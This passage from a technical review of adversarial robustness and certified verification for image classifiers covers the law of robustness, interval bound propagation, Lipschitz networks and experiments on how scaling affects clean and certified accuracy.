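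If all images that could ever occur were at least 2r from any image of a different class, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It would assign each input to the class that has the nearest member. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so it is still classified as a cat. Each of these distances has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so robustness is also easy to prove. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification and comes from current training methods.

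But they measured only the images in the datasets, and they acknowledge that their result doesn't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on all images. Separation within a sample is weak evidence, because samples from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would also be separated. With 10,000 weak features and a sample the size of CIFAR-10, every two inputs of opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while 2ε is only 0.12. Yet no classifier for that task can combine 99% clean accuracy with more than 19% robust accuracy.

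An experiment by Yang and colleagues raises the same doubt. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distances were still 0.125 among training images and 0.098 between test and training images, both above 2ε. No classifier can predict random labels on new images, so a dataset can pass the separation test even when there is nothing to learn.

To show that ordinary network designs can represent an accurate and robust classifier, they also trained networks with access to the test images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. A network of that size can evidently be accurate and robust on those 10,000 test images, but this one may have memorized them.

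Without the test images in training, the results were much worse. A CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks withstood them on about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on the test images. A network trained only for accuracy reached 93.8% on the test images. The network trained against attacks could fit the training data robustly, but its robustness didn't generalize.

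Some of this loss was avoidable. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to a method that penalizes changes in the output under attack. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, a similar run raised accuracy under attack by almost four points but clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, leaving clean accuracy nine points below the ordinary network's.

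### Robustness can require far more data

Even when a robust classifier exists, there may be too little data to learn it. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove this with a task built as follows:

1. Every feature except the last is +1 or −1 at random.
2. A fixed rule assigns a class to each pattern of these large features. The rule is itself random, so the class of one pattern reveals nothing about the class of another.
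3. The last feature gives away the class, but its size is tiny, for example 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other.

A classifier that uses only the last feature is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can erase that feature with a change of 0.01. The rule in step 2 is a perfect robust classifier, because small changes can't alter the signs of the large features. But a network would have to train on nearly every pattern to learn that rule.

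For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 features. The 22 large ones form about 4.2 million patterns, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Once the attacker erases the last feature, any learning method does no better than chance on the other patterns, so its average robust accuracy stays below 51%.

The classes in this task are well separated, since two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one large feature. Separation therefore guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a realistic amount of data. Prach and Lampert also prove that if a classifier robust in the ℓ∞ norm exists, a robust classifier can always be learned from enough data, but the number of examples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. For images with as many values as CIFAR-10's (3,072) and a margin of 0.1, the guarantee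 requires 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples. Real images have far more structure than the worst case, so they must require far fewer examples, but nobody knows how many.

Prach and Lampert report that larger training sets reliably increased robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found directions along which images vary very little but that still let an ordinary network classify well. A robust classifier can't use these directions because a small perturbation overwhelms the variation along them. So real images contain useful but fragile features, much like those in both artificial tasks.

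The two explanations differ over whether the features that remain, once a classifier has to ignore the fragile ones, are enough to determine the class. If they are, more data or better training could recover the lost accuracy; otherwise, some of it is lost for good. Prach and Lampert cite human vision as evidence that they are enough, since people are usually accurate and unaffected by small perturbations. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that people can be less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use features that people ignore.

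Tsipras and colleagues found that training against attacks could improve clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, but lowered it as the training set grew. These results don't settle whether a shortage of data causes the conflict, because ordinary training could learn the fragile features from a moderate number of examples while robust training still needed many more.

If data are the main limit, extra parameters won't help much on their own. Prach and Lampert report that even Lipschitz networks, despite their restricted layers, can fit the training data robustly and fail only on new data, but Hu and colleagues found that such networks underfit CIFAR-10. The radius and the length of training may explain part of the difference, since Prach and Lampert usually trained their final networks for 3,000 passes through the data.

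### Ordinary training can miss a robust network

When many networks fit the training data, the training method determines which one it produces. Researchers call its tendency toward certain solutions its implicit bias. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that this bias can lead to a network that generalizes well but is fragile, even though a robust network that generalizes equally well exists.

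Their inputs form k clusters in d dimensions, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centers μ₁ to μ_k have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. A two-layer ReLU network with one neuron per cluster can classify these inputs robustly:

f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ ReLU(4μⱼ·x/d − 2),

where yⱼ is the label of cluster j. At the center of a cluster, the input to its own neuron is 4 − 2 = 2. For every other neuron it is about −2, so only one neuron is on. With d = 10,000, an attacker has to move an input at a cluster center by at least 50, measured in the ℓ₂ norm, to change the answer.

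Ordinary training finds a different solution. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves, for exactly perpendicular cluster centers, that gradient descent points each neuron toward the average of all the centers in one class. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class. An attacker can move the input slightly away from all 50 centers of its own class and slightly toward the other 50. Each move has little effect, but the averaging network adds them up, and a total change of length 10 is enough to reach the decision boundary. The proof requires many more dimensions than this example has, so the example only illustrates how the two networks differ.

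More generally, the robust network's answers stay the same under input changes proportional to √d, while changes proportional to √(d/k) are enough to alter the trained network's answers. Frei and colleagues prove this for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, provided that both classes contain a substantial share of the clusters. The same perturbation, added or subtracted depending on the class, changes the trained network's answer on nearly every test input.

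The explanation lies in the size of the weights. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow moves toward a solution of the following problem, or at least toward a point that satisfies its first-order conditions:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where θ contains all the weights and biases. Neurons that serve many clusters at once can meet these conditions with small weights. For examples at the 100 cluster centers, the averaging network needs a ½‖θ‖² of only about 0.14. The robust network needs about 100, mostly because of its biases. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), an earlier paper with a similar result, notes that maximizing the margin relative to the weights can even contradict robustness.

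Extra neurons don't remove this bias, because the theorem of Frei and colleagues holds at every width. A result known as the law of robustness suggests that robust networks may need many parameters, but the theorem shows that having many parameters doesn't guarantee robustness.

Accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this task, since both networks are almost perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs. The theorem therefore helps explain why ordinary networks are fragile, but not why networks trained against attacks lose accuracy. It also covers only two-layer networks, ordinary training and artificial data that a linear classifier could separate.

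Changing the training task can reverse the outcome. Li and colleagues prove that if the labels identify the cluster instead of just the class, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster, and the network withstands input changes proportional to √d. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by dividing the ten classes into two groups. Networks trained on all ten labels withstood attacks on the two-group task better than networks trained on only the two group labels, and a similar test on MNIST gave the same result. A fragile network can also fit the extra labels perfectly, so the labels don't force a network to be robust, but the implicit bias of training helps make it robust in this case.

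### A perfect score doesn't identify a robust network

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) argues that computing and verifying accurate, stable networks can be extremely hard even when such networks exist. Its theorem shows that a perfect score on the training and test data doesn't reveal whether a network is stable.

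They place one class at the corners of a cube in n dimensions, each corner at distance 1 from the center. The other class lies at the same distance from the center but outside a slightly larger cube. Half the data come from each class. In the ReLU case, a network with 2n hidden neurons computes

s(x) = −Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − c) + ReLU(−xᵢ − c)],

and answers 1 if s(x) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. It therefore answers 1 exactly when every coordinate of x lies between −c and c.

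If c = 1/√n, the corners lie on the decision boundary. The network classifies all of them correctly, but a small random change leaves a corner inside the cube only if the change points inward in all n directions, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten dimensions, 99.9% of small random changes alter the answer, and this affects about half of the data. A slightly larger c makes the network robust on every input in the data. The two networks have the same weights and can have arbitrarily close biases, and neither makes any errors on the training or test data.

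The theorem assumes a first hidden layer of at least 2n neurons, ReLU-like activations, a final threshold that turns the score into 0 or 1, and a loss that depends only on those final answers at individual data points. A loss that covers the region around each point, as in training against attacks or certified training, can differ between the two networks. Bastounis and colleagues accept that training against attacks could help, but warn that checking the whole region may take too much computation in high dimensions.

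Limiting the Lipschitz constant K would not help by itself. The score at each corner is zero, so the certified radius |s(x)|/K is zero however small K is.

The theorem doesn't show that training would find the fragile network, or that verifying either network is hard. A verifier could reject the fragile network immediately, since almost any small change at a corner is a counterexample.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a network can be robust on all the training and test data but fragile on some future inputs. They conclude that minimizing the risk requires certifying a number of inputs that grows exponentially with the dimension, but that is too pessimistic if a small failure rate is tolerable. If a fraction q of inputs is fragile, a random sample of M inputs contains none of them with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. So if a verifier certifies all of 10,000 random inputs that played no part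 in choosing the network, q is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, whatever the dimension.

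## Why might extra capacity remove the conflict?

A larger network can fit its training data with a smoother function, and it has more ways to compute that function, some of them easy to verify. The argument that excess capacity could make networks both accurate and provable combines four claims:

1. Only a network with many more parameters than training examples can fit noisy data smoothly, and smoothness makes it robust.
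2. For any accurate and robust network, there is another with nearly the same outputs that interval bound propagation (IBP) can verify.
3. Extra neurons can reshape a function without moving its decision boundary, so that a simple certificate covers more of the robust inputs.
4. Certified training succeeds more reliably in wide networks.

Theorems or experiments support all four. But the theorems show only that small networks must fail, that suitable large ones exist, or that training can fit the training data, not that a larger verifiable network will generalize.

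### Fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters

A network generally needs only about n parameters to fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of values in each input. If a network with p parameters fits noisy data closely enough, its Lipschitz constant K satisfies

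K ≥ (γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise level, the average squared error that even the best possible predictions would leave, and γ is how far the training error falls below it.

This result, known as the law of robustness, rests on three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Without noise, a smooth function with few parameters might fit the data perfectly.
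- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function that changes slowly is nearly constant on most of them. This holds for high-dimensional normal distributions, for points spread evenly over a sphere, and for mixtures of such distributions.
- No parameter is enormous, and a small change in the parameters changes the output only slightly. Otherwise a single huge number could encode a whole function.

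The law is easiest to derive when every label is +1 or −1 at random. Ignoring constants, the argument runs as follows:

1. Choose one function f with Lipschitz constant K before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, its output on a random input differs from its average by t or more with probability at most about exp(−dt²/K²).
2. To fit the data, f must output +1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. At least one of these values is 1 or more away from the average, so f produces it with probability at most about exp(−d/K²).
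3. The examples are independent, so f fits all of them with probability at most about exp(−nd/K²).
4. A network with p parameters can compute infinitely many functions, but only about eᵖ of them differ noticeably. The probability that any of these fits the data is at most about exp(p − nd/K²).
5. This probability is tiny unless p is at least about nd/K². K must therefore be at least about √(nd/p).

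Real labels aren't purely random, but they contain random noise. A network can reduce its training error below the noise level only by fitting some of that noise, so the same reasoning applies.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (one per training image) | 55 |
| 2.5 million | 7.8 |
| 154 million (nd) | 1 |

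The constants are unknown, so only the ratios are meaningful. The lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is about 55 times as high with one parameter per image as with 154 million parameters. For the same score differences, a Lipschitz certificate would then guarantee a radius about 55 times smaller. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues trained has about 2.5 million parameters, so its lower limit is about 8 times as high as with 154 million.

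For idealized data, about nd parameters are also enough. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions almost certainly lie at least a distance of 1 apart. A function can therefore fit the data by placing a smooth bump at each training input. Each bump is as high as that input's label and fades to zero within a distance of 1. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. However, a smooth fit to the training data does not guarantee generalization. This function only memorizes, because a new random input almost certainly also lies at least 1 away from every training input, where the output is zero.

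Compressing a large network after training doesn't avoid the law. If most of the weights are zero, the limit depends mainly on the number of nonzero weights. Training a small network to imitate a large one relaxes the limit by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size. Stopping training early can avoid the law, because it applies only to networks that fit the noise.

The law concerns robustness, not provability. It applies equally to two networks that compute the same function, such as the easy and hard versions of the two-neuron example. But it limits Lipschitz certificates, since no valid upper bound on K can be smaller than K.

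### How many parameters do real images need?

The figure of 154 million is calculated as if CIFAR-10 images varied freely in all 3,072 directions. Real images vary much less freely, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds with a smaller effective dimension in place of d. If CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of 30, for example, 1.5 million parameters would reach the threshold, and a network with one parameter per image would be only 5.5 times worse.

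Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of different sizes on MNIST to resist attacks. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts a threshold of one to ten million parameters. This is closer to the experimental results than the tens of thousands predicted by the classical rule of one parameter per example, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. Among other problems, the law concerns training error and ℓ₂ changes, while the experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

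For ImageNet, they predicted that robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest networks trained for robustness had 100 million to 1 billion. With 14 million images, this prediction requires an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. But they also cite an estimate of about 40, which would put the threshold near 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. They note that tightly clustered data can behave as if it had more dimensions, so 40 may be too low for this purpose. Still, the prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody knows to within a factor of 100.

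The threshold could also be much lower because images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that assumption and proved a weaker limit of order √(n/p), which holds for any data in a bounded space and any ℓ_q norm with q at least 1. Under this limit, about as many parameters as examples might be enough. They point out that CIFAR-10 can be fit robustly by networks with about a million parameters, which is 20 times the number of images but less than 1% of nd. This doesn't refute the stronger law, because a network can withstand attacks on the training images without having a small Lipschitz constant.

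Wu and colleagues also proved that, however many parameters a network has, any function that closely fits n noisy examples in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d) or more. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, but in ten dimensions it would be about 3. When the number of examples is exponential in the dimension, a smooth fit becomes impossible, and they suggest training on fewer examples or adding artificial dimensions to the data. Using fewer examples could backfire, since Prach and Lampert found that robust accuracy rises with more data, and Wu and colleagues prove that learning a smooth function can require exponentially many examples.

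### From smooth functions to classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier because rescaling the scores changes the constant but not the predicted classes. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with class stability, the average ℓ₂ distance from an input to the nearest point that the network classifies differently. The paper assumes isoperimetry and considers classifiers whose training error is clearly below the lowest error that any network in the same family can achieve on new data. For these classifiers, class stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when p is at least n and the dimension is high.

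They prove this for finite families of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the family's size. For networks with continuous parameters, they instead bound the average of |f(x)|/K, which is the average radius that a Lipschitz certificate would guarantee if K were known exactly. So their theorem also applies to provable robustness, because it shows that a network that is too small and overfits can't have large Lipschitz certificates on average.

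Their experiments used fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons each, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they compared had at least 99% training accuracy. Class stability rose with width, along with test accuracy, and then leveled off. Class stability also rose with width in MNIST networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, which have no finite Lipschitz constant.

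These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for the claim about verifiability. The researchers estimated each distance with attacks at increasing radii and didn't run a verifier. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly. The largest network had about 36 million parameters, judging by its layer sizes. That is less than a quarter of nd, yet stability had already leveled off. The law's upper limit keeps rising with p, so something else probably limited stability. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks were approaching the most stable boundary compatible with their accuracy.

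Greater width didn't always improve stability. On artificial, normally distributed data, stability rose with width and then leveled off when the data were concentrated, but it eventually fell as the networks grew wider when the data were more spread out.

Both versions of the law give a size that is necessary for stability but do not show that it is sufficient. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether enough parameters and a suitable training method would guarantee stability. They cite Bombari and colleagues (2023), who found that extra parameters are sufficient in one type of very wide network, whose weights barely change during training, but not in a simpler model that keeps its randomly chosen features fixed.

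### Verifiable networks exist, but they may be enormous

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that requiring IBP proofs doesn't restrict which continuous functions a network can approximate. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which IBP returns, for every box of inputs, an interval whose ends are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

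Now let f be the margin of an accurate network that is robust but hard to verify. At every input where the smallest margin over the allowed perturbations exceeds δ, IBP can prove that the new network is robust too. In principle, the new network can keep practically all of the original's accuracy and robustness and be easy to verify. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimizer failed.

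Their proof builds the network from small pieces:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, so that f is its minimum value plus the sum of the slices.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighboring grid points.
3. For each slice, find the grid boxes on which f lies above the slice. For each of these boxes, build a "bump" out of ReLUs that equals 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
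4. Add up the bumps for each slice and clip the sum at 1. IBP can't return more than [0, 1] for a slice, however many bumps overlap.
5. Multiply each clipped sum by δ/2 and add them all to the minimum of f.

For a given box of inputs, IBP is exact on the slices well below or well above the values f takes on that box. It loses precision only on the few slices near f's minimum and maximum, and clipping keeps the error on each one small.

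The construction needs an impossible number of neurons for images. Even with only two grid cells per dimension, a 3,072-dimensional space has about 10⁹²⁵ cells, and the network may need a bump for each cell where f is high. A more efficient construction could be much smaller, but Baader and colleagues do not establish how large the network must be.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that extra width isn't always enough for IBP to verify robustness. They place points with alternating labels at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line. A network with one hidden layer can classify all of these points robustly at any radius ε below 1. But if there are at least ⌈2/ε⌉ + 5 points, IBP can't prove this for any such network, however wide. At a radius of 0.1, this happens with 25 or more points.

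The limit arises because neurons have to cancel one another. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron that switches on as the input grows stays on, so each time the output changes direction, another neuron must counteract the earlier ones. The true slope stays moderate, but IBP adds up the absolute values of the individual slopes, so its intervals widen with every change of direction. A deeper network can prevent this by clipping intermediate results, as the construction by Baader and colleagues does.

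Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit for ReLU networks of every shape and size. Their example has three points with alternating labels, spaced so that their allowed intervals touch. No ReLU network lets IBP prove the correct label on every smaller interval inside these three. This is consistent with the approximation theorem, which allows an error of δ. For any fixed radius that leaves a gap between the intervals, some network does let IBP prove the correct labels.

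Mirman and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation for the low accuracy of provable networks, but that explanation is doubtful for image classifiers. The limit for touching regions doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues found a gap between the regions around images of different classes. The limit for one hidden layer doesn't apply to the deeper networks that researchers use.

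Even when a verifiable version of a network exists, it may be hard to find. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues proved in 2020 that converting arbitrary networks into a form that IBP can analyze is NP-hard. So there is probably no fast, general way to train a network for accuracy and then rewrite it for IBP. Certified training is an easier task because it only has to produce a verifiable network that performs well, not reproduce a given one.

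### Extra neurons can make a certificate fit

The need for extra neurons is easier to see for Lipschitz certificates. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) proves that for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, there is a function with the same boundary whose certificate covers exactly the robust inputs. The certificate is exact because the winning score's lead over the runner-up in that function is proportional to the input's distance from the boundary.

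ReLU and MinMax networks can only approximate the ideal function because they are piecewise linear. The points at a fixed ℓ₂ distance from a sharp corner form an arc, which the level sets of such a network can only approximate with straight segments.

Suppose one class consists of the points whose coordinates x₁ and x₂ are both negative, and the other class contains all other points. A MinMax network with two hidden neurons can compute the score max(x₁, x₂), which is negative for the first class and positive for the second. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. At the point (0.8, 0.8), the nearest part of the boundary is the corner at (0, 0), which is 1.13 away, so the network is robust there at a radius of 1. But its score there is 0.8, so the certificate guarantees a radius of only 0.8.

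Leino trained networks on artificial data arranged around such a corner, with just enough room on each side for perfect robustness. Two hidden neurons are enough to represent a perfectly robust boundary, but not to certify every point. With 20 neurons, certified accuracy exceeded that of the ideal two-neuron network. With 200, about 100 times as many as the boundary itself requires, it came close to 100%.

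Besides leaving robust points uncertified, the smaller networks learned a less sharp corner during training. This makes the certificate fit better but moves the boundary away from where it would classify the data correctly. Too little capacity for certification can therefore lower clean accuracy, and Leino notes that certified networks tend to have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

The problem grows quickly with dimension. When d perpendicular flat surfaces meet at a corner and the network's score follows them, the certificate fails everywhere in a cube just outside the corner whose sides equal the radius. But only the points within one radius of the corner are fragile. In two dimensions, 21% of the square is robust but uncertified. In ten dimensions, 99.75% of the cube is, and some of the uncertified points are more than three times as far from the boundary as they need to be. The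 harm to accuracy depends on how often real inputs fall in such places, which these volumes don't measure.

The argument also depends on the ℓ₂ norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, which measures distance by the largest change to any coordinate, the point (0.8, 0.8) is exactly 0.8 from the boundary. This matches the score, so two neurons are enough for an exact certificate. More generally, the ℓ∞ distance to a boundary made of flat pieces is itself made of flat pieces, so a large enough network can represent it exactly. Leino's experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much extra capacity the ℓ∞ certificates on CIFAR-10 would need.

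Extra neurons may also fail to help on new data. Training rewards rounding off the score only near corners close to training examples. If a test image lies near another corner, the network may classify it correctly and robustly but still fail to certify it. Certifiability would then have to generalize, along with accuracy and robustness. Leino therefore favors smooth activation functions, which could curve around corners with fewer extra neurons.

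Mangal and colleagues, who include Leino, are more optimistic. They argue, based on Leino's ideal function, that accuracy, robustness and certifiability need not conflict. They acknowledge that approximating this function takes extra capacity and that it may be hard, or even impractical, to learn.

### Width can help certified training converge

Existence theorems don't show whether training can find the right weights. Wang, Shi and colleagues partly answered this question in 2022. They proved that if a two-layer ReLU network is wide enough and the perturbation radius is small enough, IBP training from random initial weights reaches zero robust error on the training data with high probability.

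This is the most direct support for the claim that capacity helps, because it concerns the training method researchers use and achieves robustness that IBP can prove. It also differs from the result of Frei and colleagues, in which networks trained the ordinary way stayed fragile at every width. Adding the IBP bound to the loss changes which weights training tends to produce.

But width can't make up for a radius that is too large. The limit of Mirman and colleagues applies to two-layer networks because they have one hidden layer. For 25 points with alternating labels, IBP can prove such a network robust only at a radius below 0.1, even if the network has a billion neurons. IBP also computes looser intervals for random weights in wider layers, so a wide network starts training at a disadvantage.

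Mirman and colleagues say that positive results like these don't explain the gap between provable and ordinary networks, and even seem to contradict it. The results and the gap may be compatible because the convergence theorem covers only training data. A network could be provably robust on every training image and still do badly on new ones.

### Robust generalization may need far larger networks

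Fitting noisy labels smoothly can itself widen the gap between training and test performance, according to More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*. Consider the squared error under the worst allowed change of size ε. If a network fits every training label exactly, this error is at most (Kε)² on the training data, because the output can't change by more than Kε. On new data it is at least σ², because no network can predict the noise. The gap is therefore at least

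σ² − (Kε)².

For example, suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and a random 1% of them are wrong, which makes σ² about 0.04. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error is at most 0.01 on the training data and at least 0.04 on new data. A smoother network has a larger guaranteed gap between the two errors, because it gives the wrong answer throughout the region around each mislabeled example. The extra capacity that the law of robustness requires lets a network fit the wrong labels smoothly, but this doesn't help on new data. The loss of accuracy is small when few labels are wrong, so it can't explain most of the accuracy that robust networks lack.

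A more serious objection is that robust generalization can require a much larger network than robustly fitting the training data. Li, Jin and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some tasks with well-separated classes, a moderately large network can fit the training data robustly, but robustness on new data requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the input dimension. This can happen even when a linear classifier is perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs.

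Prach and Lampert's task shows why the required network size can grow so fast. A robust classifier has to ignore the one tiny feature and store the randomly assigned class of every pattern of large features. With 22 large features, that means storing about 4.2 million random bits, which takes at least 131,000 parameters of 32 bits each. Each additional large feature doubles this minimum, so 60 large features would require more than 10¹⁶ parameters.

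This is far more than the law of robustness requires, because the law concerns only the size needed to fit the training examples smoothly. With 50,000 examples and 61 features, nd is about 3 million. A network of that size might fit all the training data smoothly, but it could not be robust on most new inputs.

Images are much more regular than a random table of classes, so they should need far fewer parameters than this. Li, Jin and colleagues also proved that when the data vary in only k dimensions, a network of size exponential in k is enough, though some tasks of this kind still require exponential growth in k. Bubeck and Sellke cite published estimates that the effective dimension is slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. An exponential requirement might therefore be feasible for MNIST but not for ImageNet.

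## What has happened when verifiable networks were made larger?

Making a verifiable network larger has usually raised both its clean and its certified accuracy, but it has not closed the gap between them. Doubling the width of an interval-trained network has mostly added less than one percentage point to each. Lipschitz networks have gained more, and one 2026 design was still improving at two billion parameters. But on small datasets, making a Lipschitz network larger can lower its certified accuracy at larger radii unless the training data grow too.

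### Width and depth in interval training

Mao and colleagues trained the standard CNN7 network at two or four times its usual width. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Setting | Training | Standard width | Wider network | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.44% / 93.26% | 97.66% / 93.35% | 4× |
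| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 98.82% / 93.38% | 98.48% / 93.85% | 4× |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% / 55.85% | 68.06% / 56.18% | 2× |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43% / 60.87% | 80.46% / 62.03% | 2× |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 79.89% / 63.28% | 2× |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% / 34.17% | 47.83% / 33.98% | 2× |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78% / 34.12% | 51.56% / 34.95% | 2× |
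| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33% / 19.46% | 25.40% / 19.92% | 2× |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63% / 21.21% | 28.97% / 21.36% | 2× |

Certified accuracy rose in eight of the nine settings and fell for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. IBP-R, which penalizes loose intervals only weakly, gained the most. Most of the other gains are no larger than the half-point standard deviation that Kaulen and colleagues later found between training runs. Chance could explain any one of these small gains but probably not an increase in eight of nine settings.

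Mao and colleagues note that the gains are about as large as those from several years of new training methods. But careful tuning can produce larger gains. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues' search raised SABR's clean accuracy by 2.7 points and its certified accuracy by 1.3, without widening the network.

Adding layers helps less than widening them. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, which reflects fit to the training data rather than generalization. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network should be able to fit the training data better. When they increased the width from half to 16 times the standard, the share kept rising, with diminishing returns.

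Tightness helps explain the difference. Networks with random weights lose tightness much faster as they get deeper than as they get wider, so IBP training has to restrict a deep network more strongly to make the intervals usable. In the trained networks, tightness fell as depth increased to seven layers and then rose again, which suggests that training restricted the deepest networks more strongly.

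Mao and colleagues also prove that narrow layers can widen the intervals IBP computes. Suppose a dataset of images varies in only k independent directions. One linear layer can compress each image into k numbers, and the next can restore the image exactly, but the intervals grow. If k is 30, the images have many pixels and the directions are random, IBP returns intervals about 19 times as wide as the originals. Even the best possible intervals would be more than four times as wide as the originals. If the middle layer has as many neurons as the image has values, it can copy each value and the intervals don't grow. In this example, the network needs more capacity to be verifiable than to be accurate.

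Wider networks aren't always best once researchers tune every design. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with wider, narrower, shallower and deeper versions of CNN7. The wide version did very well over the whole range of trade-offs. But standard-width networks made up more than half of SABR's combined front, mostly where certified accuracy was high. The fronts for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP each included a network with only five layers. The verifier's limit of 300 seconds per image may have favored the smaller networks.

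### Large Lipschitz networks that gained little

Before 2026, the design of a Lipschitz network often mattered more than its size. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) compared "sandwich" networks with SLL, an earlier design, on Tiny ImageNet. Radii for Lipschitz networks are measured in the ℓ₂ norm, and this comparison used a radius of 36/255.

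| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLL, small | 167 million | 26.6% | 19.5% |
| SLL, extra large | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.0% |
| Sandwich | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The sandwich network beat an SLL network with 28 times as many parameters, probably because its Lipschitz bound is closer to its true Lipschitz constant. A sandwich layer bounds the weights before and after each activation together, so a single weight matrix can stretch vectors as long as the whole network stays within its limit. When Wang and Manchester fitted a simple curve with a Lipschitz limit of 10, the steepest slope they found was 94% of the limit in the sandwich network and 68% in the SLL network.

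A better design doesn't always make up for a smaller size. On CIFAR-100, an SLL network with 236 million parameters certified 36.5% of images, compared with 35.3% for a sandwich network with 26 million.

Where designers add parameters also matters. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu and colleagues added eight fully connected layers near the output of LiResNet, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.0% to 73.4%. Using sixteen layers instead raised it only to 73.7%. Making the eight layers orthogonal, along with some other changes, raised it to 75.6%. Layers that mix information between distant parts of the image work well in ordinary networks, but added at most 0.3 points here.

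### LipNeXt

Most Lipschitz networks had no more than 32 million parameters, partly because keeping their layers orthogonal took so much computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removed much of that computation and trained networks with up to two billion parameters.

Earlier methods computed each orthogonal matrix from a set of unrestricted numbers at every training step. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X itself and updates it by

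X ← X exp(Δ),

where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix. The exponential of such a matrix is a rotation, so X stays orthogonal. Large networks need small training steps, which makes Δ small enough that I + Δ + Δ²/2, sometimes with one or two further terms, is almost exact. After each pass through the data, the program replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove the accumulated error.

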